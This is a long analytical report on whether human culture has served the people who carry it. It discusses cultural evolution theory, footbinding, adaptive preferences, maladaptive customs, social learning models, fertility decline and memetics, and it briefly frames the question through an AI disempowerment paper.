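# Was human culture ever aligned with human interests?

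## What would it mean for a culture to serve the people who carry it?

Researchers on cultural evolution use "culture" to mean the beliefs, practices, values, skills and works that people acquire from one another rather than by genetic inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats as typical a definition by Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the field, in which culture is information that people learn from others through teaching, imitation and other social learning, and that can affect what they do. In this sense, individual people hold pieces of culture, such as knowing how to make a Cornish pasty. "Cornish culture" is shorthand for what many such people hold, so the claim that it is good for them combines many claims about separate things.

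Cooks make sponge cake in several versions, with butter or oil, three eggs or four. Each version is a cultural variant, which is one form of an idea or practice that competes with other forms for adoption. Cooks learn their version from a parent, a neighbour or a book. Some versions do better than others, because guests ask for the recipe or because a cook who has tried forty cakes keeps going back to the same five. On the usual account, evolution needs only variation, transmission and differential success. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds the same core in the standard summaries of Darwin's theory, and Mesoudi (2011), in *Cultural Evolution*, asks whether culture meets the equivalent conditions. None of these three conditions requires the cake to be good for the people who eat it.

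According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin reject the comparison with biology because they think it leaves out the power relations that explain much cultural change. This is a fair warning, since a custom may persist only because a landlord or a mother-in-law insists on it. But it doesn't refute the weaker claim that cultural variants become more or less common as people learn, choose and pressure one another, and that claim is enough for asking whose interests the result serves.

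Fitness means success in leaving copies, so a claim about fitness has to specify what is being copied, whether that is a person's genes, a group or an idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman argued that as smaller families spread in Italy, women learned the practice from peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. If daughters had learned only from their own mothers, women with many children would have passed on the large-family habit to more daughters each generation, and it would have become the norm. The idea of a small family therefore spread even though it lowered the biological fitness of the women who adopted it. Biologists call such a practice maladaptive, but hardly anyone would conclude that the women were worse off.

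Recent writing on AI has made it a live question whom culture serves. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that culture stayed roughly aligned with human interests because ideas needed human hosts, the people who hold an idea and can pass it on, and that AI could end this need. Whether AI would then create a misalignment or only worsen an existing one depends on how well aligned culture was to begin with.

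### Six standards and one custom

"Aligned with human interests" can mean at least six things.

| Standard | A custom serves a person to the extent that she... |
|---|---|
| Biological fitness | leaves more surviving descendants |
| Health and survival | lives longer, with less disease and injury |
| Experienced welfare | feels better over the course of her life |
| Satisfied preferences | gets more of what she in fact wants |
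| Preferences endorsed on reflection | gets more of what she would want if she knew the facts and had compared the alternatives |
| Capabilities | has the real freedom to do and be what matters, such as moving about, learning and choosing her work |

For many customs, the choice of standard hardly matters. Handwashing, for example, does well by nearly every standard. The choice matters more for footbinding, which Chinese families practised for about a thousand years until the twentieth century. *Understanding the form and function in Chinese bound foot from last-generation cases* describes how an adult bent a small girl's four lesser toes under the sole and drew the forefoot towards the heel with bandages, which left a very short foot with a steep arch.

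Birth counts from one study give no sign that footbinding worked against the genes of the women who underwent it. *A Study on Bone Mass in Elderly Chinese Foot-Binding Women* (Pan, Qin et al., 2013) compared 204 elderly women with bound feet to 104 without in Luliang County, Yunnan. The women with bound feet had given birth 7.02 times on average, and the others 6.21. This is thin evidence for a benefit, because the women with bound feet were three years older on average, and an earlier cohort may have had larger families anyway. The sample also includes only women who lived past sixty, and the figures count births rather than surviving children.

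The medical evidence on foot binding is more mixed than the deformity would suggest. *Distorting Nature* (1883) relays an American missionary's account from Swatow of ulcers, flesh sloughing off the sole and toes dropping off during binding. *Chinese Foot Binding* (1924) cites a surgeon in Shanghai who reported that in extreme cases a girl could lose her whole foot to gangrene. Both accounts come from Western observers, and a surgeon sees the worst cases, so neither shows how common these injuries were. The damage looks narrower in old age. Pan and colleagues scanned 102 elderly women and found osteoporosis in 82 percent of those with bound feet and 80 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that both groups built up bone by doing the same farm work when young.

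The childhood pain is undisputed, and it has to count heavily in any judgment based on experienced welfare. Nobody can now work out how far an adult's pride in her feet made up for it.

It is fairly clear that the pride was real, which makes footbinding look much better by the standard of satisfied preferences. The 1924 account describes the foot as "a possession of the utmost importance" to a Chinese woman. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) drew on interviews with thousands of elderly women from mostly rural counties, 57.3 percent of whom had undergone the practice. Many had taken off the bindings for a time, to avoid a government fine or to flee the Japanese army, and put them back on when the danger passed. People do not usually resume a painful custom unless they, or those around them, want it. But the person who suffered most had no say at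 the start. Binding began at about the age of five, and in 87 percent of cases the girl's mother did it.

Would the mothers have endorsed footbinding on reflection? Their best-known reason was that it improved a daughter's marriage prospects, and for most families this was mistaken. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips cite earlier research which found that, through most of the early twentieth century, binding made no significant difference to whether most women married or whether they married into a better-off household. A mother who learned this might still have had other reasons to bind her daughter's feet. Girls who did handicraft work, particularly for sale or wages, were more likely to have bound feet, so the custom may have suited households that wanted a daughter to sit and spin. The correlation doesn't establish this, and even if it did, the household's reason is not obviously one that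 the daughter would accept.

The harm from foot binding is clearest when we look at women's capabilities. *A Pilot Study on Gait Kinematics of Old Women with Bound Feet* reports that walking, squatting and rising from a chair were difficult, that running and jumping were nearly impossible, and that keeping women at home was part of the purpose. Some women seem to have managed better. *Functional Adaptation of the Calcaneus in Historical Foot Binding* mentions survivors from rural families, without servants to help them, who could dance, ride a bicycle and even bowl. But the custom deserves no credit for their resourcefulness, because they could have done all of these things on natural feet.

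People could judge footbinding differently without disagreeing about any of the facts. A biologist with only the birth counts could call it harmless, an economist who saw women rebind their feet could conclude that they wanted it, and a doctor or a philosopher of capabilities would call it plainly an injury.

### When a culture supplies the wants

Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. This works as a first approximation for a market, but it is harder to apply to culture because, as they note in a footnote, people get much of what they want, believe and value from their culture.

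Let S(A|B) be how well life under custom A satisfies the wants that people acquire under custom B. In a society that binds feet, S(bound|bound) may well be higher than S(unbound|bound), while in a society that does not, S(unbound|unbound) is higher than S(bound|unbound). Each custom can therefore score higher on the wants that go with it, and these scores give us no way to rank the two. Worse, a culture can raise its own score either by giving people more of what they want or by bringing them to want what they already have, and we can't tell from the score which it did.

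Philosophers discuss this as the problem of adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of the fox who decides he does not like the grapes he cannot reach. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement if the arrangement has already narrowed those wants. He was concerned with preferences that change without the person's noticing, because an option is closed. He did not think every want with a social history was suspect, since someone may deliberately learn to enjoy what she can have, or try two ways of life and come to prefer one. As a rough test, he suggested that a merely adaptive preference tends to reverse if the option opens again, whereas a preference based on experience of both options tends to stay.

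In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, health officials near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Close to half of the widowers called it poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that neither contentment nor complaint is a safe guide to how someone is doing, and proposed looking at what people are able to do and be. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described a similar pattern in the life of Jayamma, who had carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. Only men moved up to better-paid work there, and Jayamma seems to have regarded this as simply how things were. Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities, including life, bodily health and bodily integrity, that people ought to have whether or not they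 have learned to ask for them.

The obvious worry is who writes the list. Sen declined to fix one and left the matter to public discussion. Uma Narayan, a philosopher who wrote about veiled women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi, objected that outsiders are too quick to see women who are striking a bargain as dupes of patriarchy. The women she described disliked some things about the veil and valued others, and they knew what they would lose by giving it up. A mother in Sichuan who bound her daughter's feet because she expected future in-laws to care about them need not have had a distorted preference. She had few options, and her belief about in-laws was false for most families.

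This objection seems right, but it limits the use of the idea more than it refutes it. We cannot dismiss a preference merely because it is odd or formed under constraint, without a specific sign that something went wrong, such as a false belief behind it or an option that was closed before the person could compare. Footbinding shows both signs. It rested on the mistaken belief about marriage, and once a woman's arch had broken, she could loosen the cloth but could not get a natural foot back, so even if she sincerely preferred small feet, she was choosing only among the options that remained.

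Kulveit and colleagues reply to their own footnote that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare, even if culture largely determines preferences. This is true only if welfare means something other than getting what one wants, such as health, felt experience or capabilities. With this reply, they abandon the definition of alignment they began with, without saying so.

### Edgerton and the relativists

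If some standards do not depend on what a culture teaches people to want, we can ask whether long-standing customs meet them. For much of the twentieth century, anthropologists tended to assume that they did. Robert Edgerton, himself an anthropologist, challenged this assumption in *Sick Societies* (1992) and a later chapter, *Traditional Beliefs and Practices* (2000). He disputed the inference that a lasting custom must do some good because people would otherwise have dropped it. He reported picking ethnographic monographs more or less at random and finding that no more than a handful analysed the harmful consequences of any belief or practice. So few observers had looked, he argued, that we do not know how common harmful customs are in small societies.

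Edgerton calls these customs "maladaptive", by which he means more than that they reduce the number of descendants. Kirkus Reviews (1992) summarises his sense as customs that compromise a people's well-being. In the book, he counts a custom as maladaptive if it causes a population or its culture to die out, leaves so many members dissatisfied that the society's viability is in danger, or damages health so badly that people can no longer meet their own needs or keep their institutions going.

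One of his cases is the Maring of New Guinea, among whom close relatives of a dead person could not plant or harvest in the gardens for several weeks. When deaths among the poorly fed became more frequent, a larger number of healthy adults had to go without food in mourning, and people began to accuse one another of causing the deaths by sorcery. The Ijaw of Nigeria, by his account, wanted more children above all else, yet Ijaw parents killed twins of either sex. This custom appears to fail by the Ijaw's own standard, although one could answer that twins were not the kind of children they wanted.

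Edgerton argues that people everywhere judge risks poorly, cling to their opinions and seldom discuss whether their way of fishing or farming could be better. Customs then persist because they work just well enough that nobody sees an urgent need to change them. He says the same of Americans, including engineers and physicians. In his view, a custom in any surviving society may fall anywhere on a scale from useful to harmful for everyone, and he does not claim that small societies are worse.

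Cultural relativists held that one can judge a belief or practice only within its own cultural setting. Melville Herskovits, who drafted a statement on human rights for the American Anthropological Association in 1947, argued that standards derive from particular cultures and that a declaration built on Western ones could not represent all of mankind. A relativist could likewise object that when Edgerton calls a society "sick", he presents a Western value as a medical fact. The objection has some force. But Boorse (1975), in *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness*, argues against the view that society ultimately decides what counts as disease, and for gross injuries he is surely right. A gangrenous foot is diseased even if people admire its shape. How much a healthy foot should matter compared with beauty or propriety is still a question of value, which medical knowledge cannot settle.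 Edgerton also draws on the views of insiders. Kirkus Reviews notes that he spoke with members of small societies who admitted to mixed feelings about their traditions, and in some cases to repugnance.

Some relativists went further and said that outsiders cannot really understand another culture, whose members may even reason differently. Edgerton grants that a foreign observer may never grasp some meanings, but points out that nobody has shown that people in different cultures reason in fundamentally different ways, as the stronger claim requires.

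The historical objection is harder to dismiss. Europeans had ranked whole peoples on a ladder of progress and used the ranking to justify ruling them. Edgerton accepts this, and even says that the relativists' respect for other people's values may have done more good for human dignity than harm to science. Alfred Kroeber, one of the eminent anthropologists Edgerton lists as having eventually given up relativism, shows why the suspicion lingers. In 1948 he likened the influential people of "ancient and retarded" cultures to the mentally unwell of modern ones. But the remedy is to stop ranking peoples, which still leaves room to judge customs. A judgment about a mourning taboo or foot-binding concerns the custom, and usually sides with someone within the society who suffers by it. The demand that everyone respect every culture is also itself a standard for all cultures, so a consistent relativist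 can't make it. None of this counts against relativism as a rule of method, which is to find out what a practice means to a culture's members before judging it. *Are All Cultures Equal?*, in the Wilson Quarterly, summarises the sociologist Dennis Wrong's argument that the anthropological doctrine did not originally mean that all cultures are morally equal.

Edgerton's collection of striking cases cannot show how common such cases are, as he partly concedes. Kirkus Reviews also found circular reasoning in his account of how societies collapse. His first criterion invites that risk, because if one calls a custom harmful on the grounds that the society failed, one cannot then use the harm to explain the failure. He does establish that a custom's persistence is poor evidence of its benefit, so alignment has to be shown case by case.

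### Whose interests, compared with what, and how closely

Even with a standard for judging whether a custom serves people, we still have to specify which people. A daughter's unpaid or ill-paid spinning could enrich a household at her expense. A raiding custom may profit the raiders and ruin the village across the river, and a way of farming may feed the living but exhaust the soil for their descendants. Edgerton allows for customs that benefit some members of a society while harming others, and the people harmed in his examples are often women and children. Adding up how individuals fare also doesn't always answer a question about the group. *Can Societies Be Ill* distinguishes a society with many sick members from a society that is itself sick. Conversely, an army can be in excellent order while its soldiers are miserable.

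Whether a custom serves people depends just as much on what it is compared with. Clyde Kluckhohn and Dorothea Leighton, in their classic study of the Navaho, granted that belief in witches caused fear, violence and sometimes the suffering of innocent people. They thought the benefits outweighed these harms, because the Navaho could direct at witches the hostility they felt towards relatives, and because fear of accusation kept the rich and the ceremonially powerful in check. They may be right if the alternative is a Navaho society with the same tensions and no outlet for them. Edgerton objects that other societies had dealt with the same tensions with less conflict. Both assessments could be correct, since they compare the belief with different alternatives. The assessment of footbinding also depends on whether one imagines a single family giving up the custom or everyone giving it up together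 (why people may be unable to act together is a separate problem).

Finally, "aligned" can express a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that, across the whole range from harmful to beneficial, cultural variants that do more for their hosts, by whatever standard, tend to spread better, so that better customs generally displace worse ones. The weak claim is only that variants disappear when they are harmful enough to ruin the people who carry them. Among the rest, how well a variant spreads may have little to do with what it does for its hosts. Kulveit and colleagues assert some of each. They write that variants with genuine benefits often spread further, because they helped their host communities to flourish, and that the harm from the rest was "naturally bounded", because communities with very destructive customs tended to lose out to others. Footbinding is awkward for the strong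 claim, because it crippled girls for a thousand years. It is compatible with the weak claim, because the women still went on to have seven children each.

In the rest of this report, harm means damage to health, survival or experienced welfare unless otherwise stated. I use these standards because a culture has the least influence over how they are judged, and because historians and experimenters have the most data on them. I also consider capabilities when a custom restricts what some people may do without making them ill. Biological fitness is the right measure for models of how people and customs evolve, but a poor measure of how well someone's life went. What people want is still evidence, often the best available, but it carries full weight only if they knew what the custom did and had an alternative.

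## Why are people open to ideas that harm them?

A mother who bound her daughter's feet did what her own mother and her neighbours had done, and she had no good way to check whether it would help the girl marry. Boyd and Richerson argue in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* that taking customs on trust like this is a drawback of learning from one another with little effort, which people can't do without. Their argument belongs to dual-inheritance theory, the view that people inherit both genes and culture, and that each evolves in its own way while affecting the other.

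### Recipes that nobody understands

Bitter manioc, a root that many Amazonian peoples live on, contains cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the starch and fibre to stand for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent the immediate stomach trouble, so a cook who tested the recipe could drop most of the work, see no immediate harm, and slowly poison her family. Because even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious damage over the years, *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* counts manioc processing among the practices that people have to keep up against their own reasoning.

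An expedition that set out across Australia in 1860 shows how badly intelligent people can do without such a recipe. On the way back, Robert Burke, William Wills and their companion King ran out of food. They had seen Aboriginal people make bread from nardoo, a water fern, and came to live on it themselves. According to Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, they ate what seemed to be enough but still grew weaker, because nardoo is toxic and hard to digest unless it is processed properly. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because the Yantruwanta, who knew the method, took him in. The explorers had also been copying when they made the bread, but they had not learned how to treat the spores.

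Boyd and Richerson argue that evolution didn't give people this benefit together with a filter against bad customs because a good enough filter would need too much information. They compare it to the sense of taste. Bitterness is a rough sign of poison, but some poisons aren't bitter, and some bitter plants make good food or medicine. A chemistry lab on the tongue would do better, but no body could support one. A young Aleut learning to build kayaks has a similar problem. He can try one or two changes and compare the boats he sees, but he can't tell much from so few cases, so he does best to copy his father and cousins with small alterations. Over many generations, the alterations add up to a seaworthy boat that may weigh less than 15 kilograms, though no single builder could have judged the whole design.

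People also have to rely on copying for questions such as what causes malaria or how many husbands a woman should have, where trials are slow and the results are hard to see. Natural selection will favour heavy copying if it is beneficial on average, even though copiers sometimes pick up a dangerous belief. People will therefore adopt some harmful customs, but this reasoning doesn't establish how many, and most of the later disagreement is about that.

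### Whom to copy

People decide whom or what to copy using rules of thumb called learning biases. Each rule saves effort but is prone to a particular kind of mistake.

Copying successful people is an obvious strategy, but it is often hard to tell what made them successful. Henrich and McElreath imagine someone who wonders whether a neighbour prospers because of how he farms, how he cooks or how he sacrifices to the spirits. If finding out would take a lot of time or effort, it makes sense to copy all three, but the imitator may then pick up useless or harmful habits along with the good ones.

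Children and newcomers may not know who is successful, but they can see whom other people defer to, and learn from them. This is called prestige bias. It can work because people defer to the skilled in return for the chance to learn from them. But it adds another source of error, because people can keep deferring to someone who has lost their skill, or defer to them on unrelated subjects, as when a champion sprinter's views on vitamins get more attention than they deserve.

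Copying the majority can be more accurate than judging alone. Suppose that blowguns bring back slightly more game than bows, and that each hunter, judging alone, has a 60 percent chance of noticing. Henrich and McElreath calculate that a hunter who copies the majority of ten others picks the blowgun about 75 percent of the time. But this works only if the ten have mostly judged for themselves. Majority copying also protects whatever is already common. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that if people learned mainly this way, a small improvement to an arrowhead would never spread, however useful. Majority copying can protect a harmful norm equally well. *Sex ratios and gender norms* argues that norms may spread for reasons separate from what they do for the people who follow them, and discusses female genital cutting, which is plainly harmful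 to women, as part of that argument.

Finally, people respond to the content of an idea. Often this serves them well, as when they prefer steel axes to stone ones because steel cuts down a tree with less work. But some ideas are easy to learn and remember merely because they fit the way human minds work, even if they are neither true nor useful. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer argued that once Fang children in Cameroon and Gabon learn that ghosts are sentient, no one needs to tell them that ghosts can see and have desires, because they infer this from their ordinary assumptions about minds. A preference that helped people in an ancient environment may also mislead them in a new one.

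### Rogers's snerdwumps

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) used an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, to show that a population with copiers need not do better than one in which everybody learns alone, even though copying saves effort.

Snerdwumps live in an environment with two possible states, each with one right practice. Every animal starts with a fitness of 1. The right practice adds 1 and the wrong one subtracts 1. An individual learner always finds the right practice, but searching for it lowers its fitness by, say, 0.7, leaving it with 1 + 1 − 0.7 = 1.3. A copier loses no fitness to searching and adopts the practice of a random member of the previous generation. In this example, each generation also has an even chance of an upheaval, after which old knowledge is no more reliable than a guess.

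The first copier in a population of learners copies someone who checked only a generation ago. Half the time that knowledge still holds, and the copier gets 2. Otherwise it gets 1 on average, as it would by guessing. Its expected fitness is therefore 1.5, compared with the learners' 1.3. But as copiers multiply, they more often copy other copiers, whose knowledge is older. If p is the share of copiers, a copier's expected fitness under Rogers's formula is 1 + 0.5(1 − p)/(1 − 0.5p).

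| Share of copiers | A copier earns | A learner earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 20% | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 57% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 90% | 1.09 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| all | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Copiers become more common for as long as they earn more than learners, and stop at about 57 percent. Everyone then earns 1.3, exactly what everyone earned before copying began. By this point 35 percent of the copiers, which is one snerdwump in five, follow the wrong practice for current conditions. Selection doesn't weed them out, because what copiers lose through error they save on the search. (Rogers's own example has costlier learning and more frequent upheavals, and it settles at 1.1 in the same way.)

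This can't be the whole truth about humans, who used copied knowledge to settle both the Arctic and the Kalahari. Rogers said so, and listed what he had left out. His copiers don't prefer successful people or better practices, never improve what they copy, and never decide case by case whether to copy. Henrich and McElreath report that Boyd and Richerson later let copiers seek out individual learners, added more practices, and made copying less accurate. Average fitness still didn't rise, but two other changes did raise it.

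One of these is to copy only when searching is hard. Suppose searching lowers the payoff by 0.4 half the time and by 1.0 the other half, which is still 0.7 on average. Snerdwumps that search when it is easy get 1.6. When it is hard, they copy from a population in which half have checked for themselves, and get 1.33. Their average is 1.47, clearly better than 1.3. The other change is to let copiers improve what they learn and pass it on, so that knowledge builds up beyond what anyone could discover in a lifetime. Henrich and McElreath expect much more from this change, and the kayak example suggests that they are right. In a more recent model, from *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, copying doesn't take hold among learners who know very little, because they have nothing worth copying, or among learners who know a great deal, because they hardly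 need to copy.

Neither change gets rid of the errors. In the example with easy and hard searches, one practice in six is still wrong at any given time. Copying can be well worth it for a population even if a steady share of its practices is wrong.

### Ideas that spread past the family

The snerdwumps' mistakes come only from out-of-date knowledge. But some ideas lower their hosts' fitness from the start and still spread beyond the family, as the small-family habit did in Italy. Boyd and Richerson call this a main difference between culture and genes.

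Suppose people without a certain idea leave one child per adult, while its hosts leave 0.75. If only parents taught it, a hundred hosts would dwindle to about six in ten generations. Now suppose each host also persuades 0.4 outsiders. Each host today then leads to 0.75 + 0.4 = 1.15 hosts in the next generation, so the number of hosts doubles in about five generations while the idea is rare.

As the idea becomes common, its hosts find fewer outsiders to convert, but their disadvantage also shrinks because they are competing with fewer large families. If people meet at random, both effects shrink in the same proportion, so the idea's share of the population keeps growing as long as the converts (0.4) outnumber the missing children (0.25). Eventually everyone holds it, and each generation is a quarter smaller than the last. A sect whose members have no children, such as the celibate Shakers,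 would need more than one convert per member, and the Shakers failed to find enough.

An idea that lowers fertility need not shrink the population if it also helps people survive. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* describes a model by Fogarty and colleagues in which such a trait can spread to everyone while the population grows.

### Falling birth rates

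The fall in birth rates is the standard example of a fitness-lowering practice that spreads. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think it is lower. Al-Ahed News' *World Faces Historic Population Decline* gives their estimate as at most 2.19, against the roughly 2.2 at which a generation replaces itself. The difference is well within the error of the data, and *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that the researchers warn against naming an exact year. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) quotes the claim that world fertility has never been below replacement before, even in wars or pandemics. The decline itself is much clearer. According to Al-Ahed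 News, fertility fell in 219 of the 236 countries and territories the researchers studied, and for 2025 they estimate 0.87 births per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran.

An idea whose followers double every five generations would spread far too slowly to produce this. Either people are picking up the idea of having small families from peers, schools and television much faster than in the example, or they are responding separately to the same change in their circumstances. The two main explanations differ on which of these is happening.

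On the prestige explanation, people win influential positions as teachers, managers or officials partly by spending years on education and work that they might have spent raising children. Many others then copy them, including people who will never hold such a position. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* describes the general form of models of this explanation, in which small-family norms begin with high-status people and reach poorer groups through social networks, mass media and other institutions. There is good evidence that something like this happens. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), the economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found that Brazilian women had fewer children in areas that received the Globo network, whose serials showed small families, and that the effect was strongest among poorer women.

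The opportunity-cost explanation doesn't require people to copy each other. When wages depend on schooling, parents give up more income by staying at home and spend more to prepare each child for work, so they have fewer children and invest more in each. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) gives a related account, in which modern life makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviewed the research and found no evidence that small families ever recover the lost biological fitness, as they would if two well-educated children went on to leave more descendants than five poor ones. It also suggests that different causes may start the decline, spread it and keep fertility low. That seems the most sensible reading. Rising costs give some couples a reason to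 stop at two, and their example makes two look normal to couples with less reason to stop.

As with the Italian women, lower fitness need not mean a worse life. Fewer pregnancies mean fewer dangerous births, and parents with two children have more time and money for each child and for themselves. Natural selection favored learning biases that led people to leave more descendants, but a woman deciding whether to have a fourth child has no duty to leave more.

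But small families are not always a choice. Abraham's *Global fertility crisis* reports a United Nations survey in 14 countries in which nearly one person in five expected to have no children, or fewer than they wanted. For these people, low fertility is at least partly a disappointment. A decision that suits a couple can also burden others, for instance if too few workers remain to pay for pensions.

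### How gullible are people?

Irons (2009), in *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, accepts that low fertility is maladaptive but doubts that culture causes it. Human desires evolved in a world without contraceptives or careers, and they may lead to maladaptive behavior in a modern one. He calls this mismatch, and it would happen even if nobody copied anybody. The Brazilian study suggests that mismatch doesn't explain all of the decline in fertility, but it can't show how much comes from copying.

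Irons makes a stronger point about witchcraft. Boyd and Richerson treat belief in witches as maladaptive because it leads people to kill the innocent. They cite the Gebusi of New Guinea, who had killed so many of their own people as supposed witches that they were close to dying out. Irons finds this case persuasive, but the Gebusi are one small group. Elsewhere, he argues, people may use accusations as weapons against rivals, so the accuser benefits from a belief that harms the accused. If so, the belief's survival is poor evidence that people are credulous, since some of them have good reason to keep it going. Irons also complains that few researchers had directly tested Boyd and Richerson's models. That was fair in 2009, although studies since then have found that people do tend to copy high-status people and majorities.

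The psychologist Hugo Mercier goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people check what they hear against what they already believe, and ask whether the speaker is competent and honest. When they can't tell, they mostly reject the message, which is why propaganda tends to fail with people who weren't already inclined to agree. Many of the false beliefs that do spread barely change how people act. In 2016 many Americans said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding abused children. Some left it bad reviews, but only one man went there with a gun to free them.

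Olivier Morin, an anthropologist, argues in *How Traditions Live and Die* (2016) that people are selective imitators, and that a tradition lasts only if it appeals to them enough that they keep passing it on. This is probably true of games and stories. But a tradition can appeal to people and still harm them. Mercier himself discusses bloodletting, which healers practised in many parts of the world, apparently because it seems natural that a sick body contains something bad that needs to come out. People didn't have to be especially trusting to accept bloodletting, and it still weakened patients. On Morin's view, some of the harm that Boyd and Richerson attribute to credulity comes from people's own intuitions.

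Mercier's and Morin's arguments are strongest where people can see what an idea does. They are weaker for a practice like preparing manioc, where a girl who trusted her own experience would drop the steps that keep her healthy. She has to take the recipe on trust, and the same trust would preserve a step that did nothing, or one that did harm too slowly for anyone to notice. Mercier can reply that she trusts people who care about her and eat the same bread. This protects her well against liars, but much less against an honest mistake that everyone around her shares.

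## Do ideas spread for their own benefit?

A mistake that everyone shares can last because nobody notices it. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that some ideas last because they lead people to pass them on, whether or not those people benefit. He used the word "meme", by analogy with "gene", for a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind. He later wrote about "viruses of the mind", by which he mostly meant religion, as Boudry recalls in *Why mind viruses are real*.

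The argument starts from variation, transmission and differential success, as with the sponge cakes. Any feature that makes people copy a version more often will become more common. Over many rounds of copying, such features accumulate until the result looks planned. None of them has to help the people who copy them.

Chain letters are a simple example. One that circulated for decades promised luck to anyone who sent out twenty copies within four days, and told of people who had broken the chain and died. Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma collected 33 versions of it from the 1980s and 1990s and worked out their family tree from the copying errors. The threat doesn't benefit the sender, who has to pay for twenty stamps. But people tend to throw away letters without a threat or a promise, so the letters that survive have one. Dawkins meant this when he wrote that a cultural trait may have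 evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself" (quoted in Hofhuis and Boudry 2019, *‘Viral’ Hunts?*). "Advantageous" here means only that the trait leads to more copies of the letter.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this into a question about anything that looks designed: who benefits? A rabid dog gains nothing by biting, but the bite spreads the virus. A custom may benefit the people who follow it, their group, or a few powerful members, but Dennett argued that we should also consider whether it benefits none of them and merely spreads well. A good bread recipe spreads because the bread is good, and he and Dawkins both thought that most culture is good for people.

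The psychologist Susan Blackmore went much further in *The Meme Machine* (1999). She counted everything that people imitate as a meme, argued that human brains grew large because memes gave an advantage to good imitators, and held that even the self that seems to choose among ideas is a bundle of memes. On this view, all culture is memes competing for minds, and nobody can judge the competition from outside it. That makes the theory less useful for the question of alignment, because if a steel axe and a chain letter are both successful memes, we need some other way to tell which is bad for us.

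### Objections to memes

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people mostly rebuild ideas rather than copy them. Suppose someone sees a five-pointed star for a few seconds and draws it from memory, and each person after that does the same with the previous drawing. The tenth drawing will still be a star, because each person recognises a star and draws the one they already know. A meaningless scribble would soon turn into something else. Many ideas therefore stay stable because of what people already have in their heads, and a theory that relies on faithful copying has the wrong mechanism.

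Dawkins thought such cases supported him. The instruction to draw a star passes down the line intact because each person corrects the last one's shaky drawing. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied differently, with mathematical models in which individuals learn quite inaccurately but the population still keeps and accumulates the variants that spread best. Sperber is probably right about ghost stories, where listeners fill in most of the detail themselves. His objection matters less when people work from a written text.

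Critics also ask where one meme stops and the next begins, and whether Catholicism, for example, is one meme or ten thousand. Dawkins answered that whatever people copy as a piece counts as a unit, so a phrase from Beethoven's Ninth becomes its own meme once a radio station uses it as a call sign. This definition is loose, but that matters little, because models of cultural evolution can track a quantity such as desired family size, which doesn't come in units.

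The philosopher Mary Midgley thought that memes distract us from people's motives, which she believed really explain history. She granted that the European witch-hunts look like a perfect case of infectious ideas, but thought that understanding them requires looking into the fears and hatreds of the people involved. She is right that we need to do this. But a judge's fear explains only why he tortures a suspect, not how the belief he acts on came to include flying on broomsticks. Millikan (2021), in *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, makes a similar distinction in biology. Evolutionary history explains what an organ is for, physiology explains how it works, and the two explanations cannot conflict. The parallel with culture is imperfect, since people can redesign an idea on purpose, while an organ can't redesign itself.

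The most damaging complaint about memetics is that it only redescribes what everyone knew, which is that catchy things spread. Even Stewart-Williams, who defends the theory in *The Case for Memetics*, worries that it is close to true by definition that surviving ideas have features that help them survive. The only good answer would be cases where memetics led to discoveries that other approaches had missed, and there were very few. The *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005, and in one of its last articles Bruce Edmonds concluded that the comparison with genes had added no power to explain or predict. Dennett kept using the idea, but *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of his later work, complained that he applied the concept so liberally that it was sometimes hard to say what the theory implied about the world.

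Meanwhile cultural evolution flourished, largely because its researchers asked narrower questions. They asked who learns from whom, with what bias, and what learners give up to do so, and they built models with quantities that one can try to measure. Some of their results are memetics under another name. For instance, they calculated how many converts an idea needs if its believers have fewer children, which is a question about how an idea succeeds when it does nothing for its hosts' genes. A colleague of Stewart-Williams calls this "stealth memetics". Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Boudry*, agrees that a separate science of memes isn't worth striving for, noting that biologists find the concept of a predator useful but have never founded a field of predatorology.

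### Millikan's challenge

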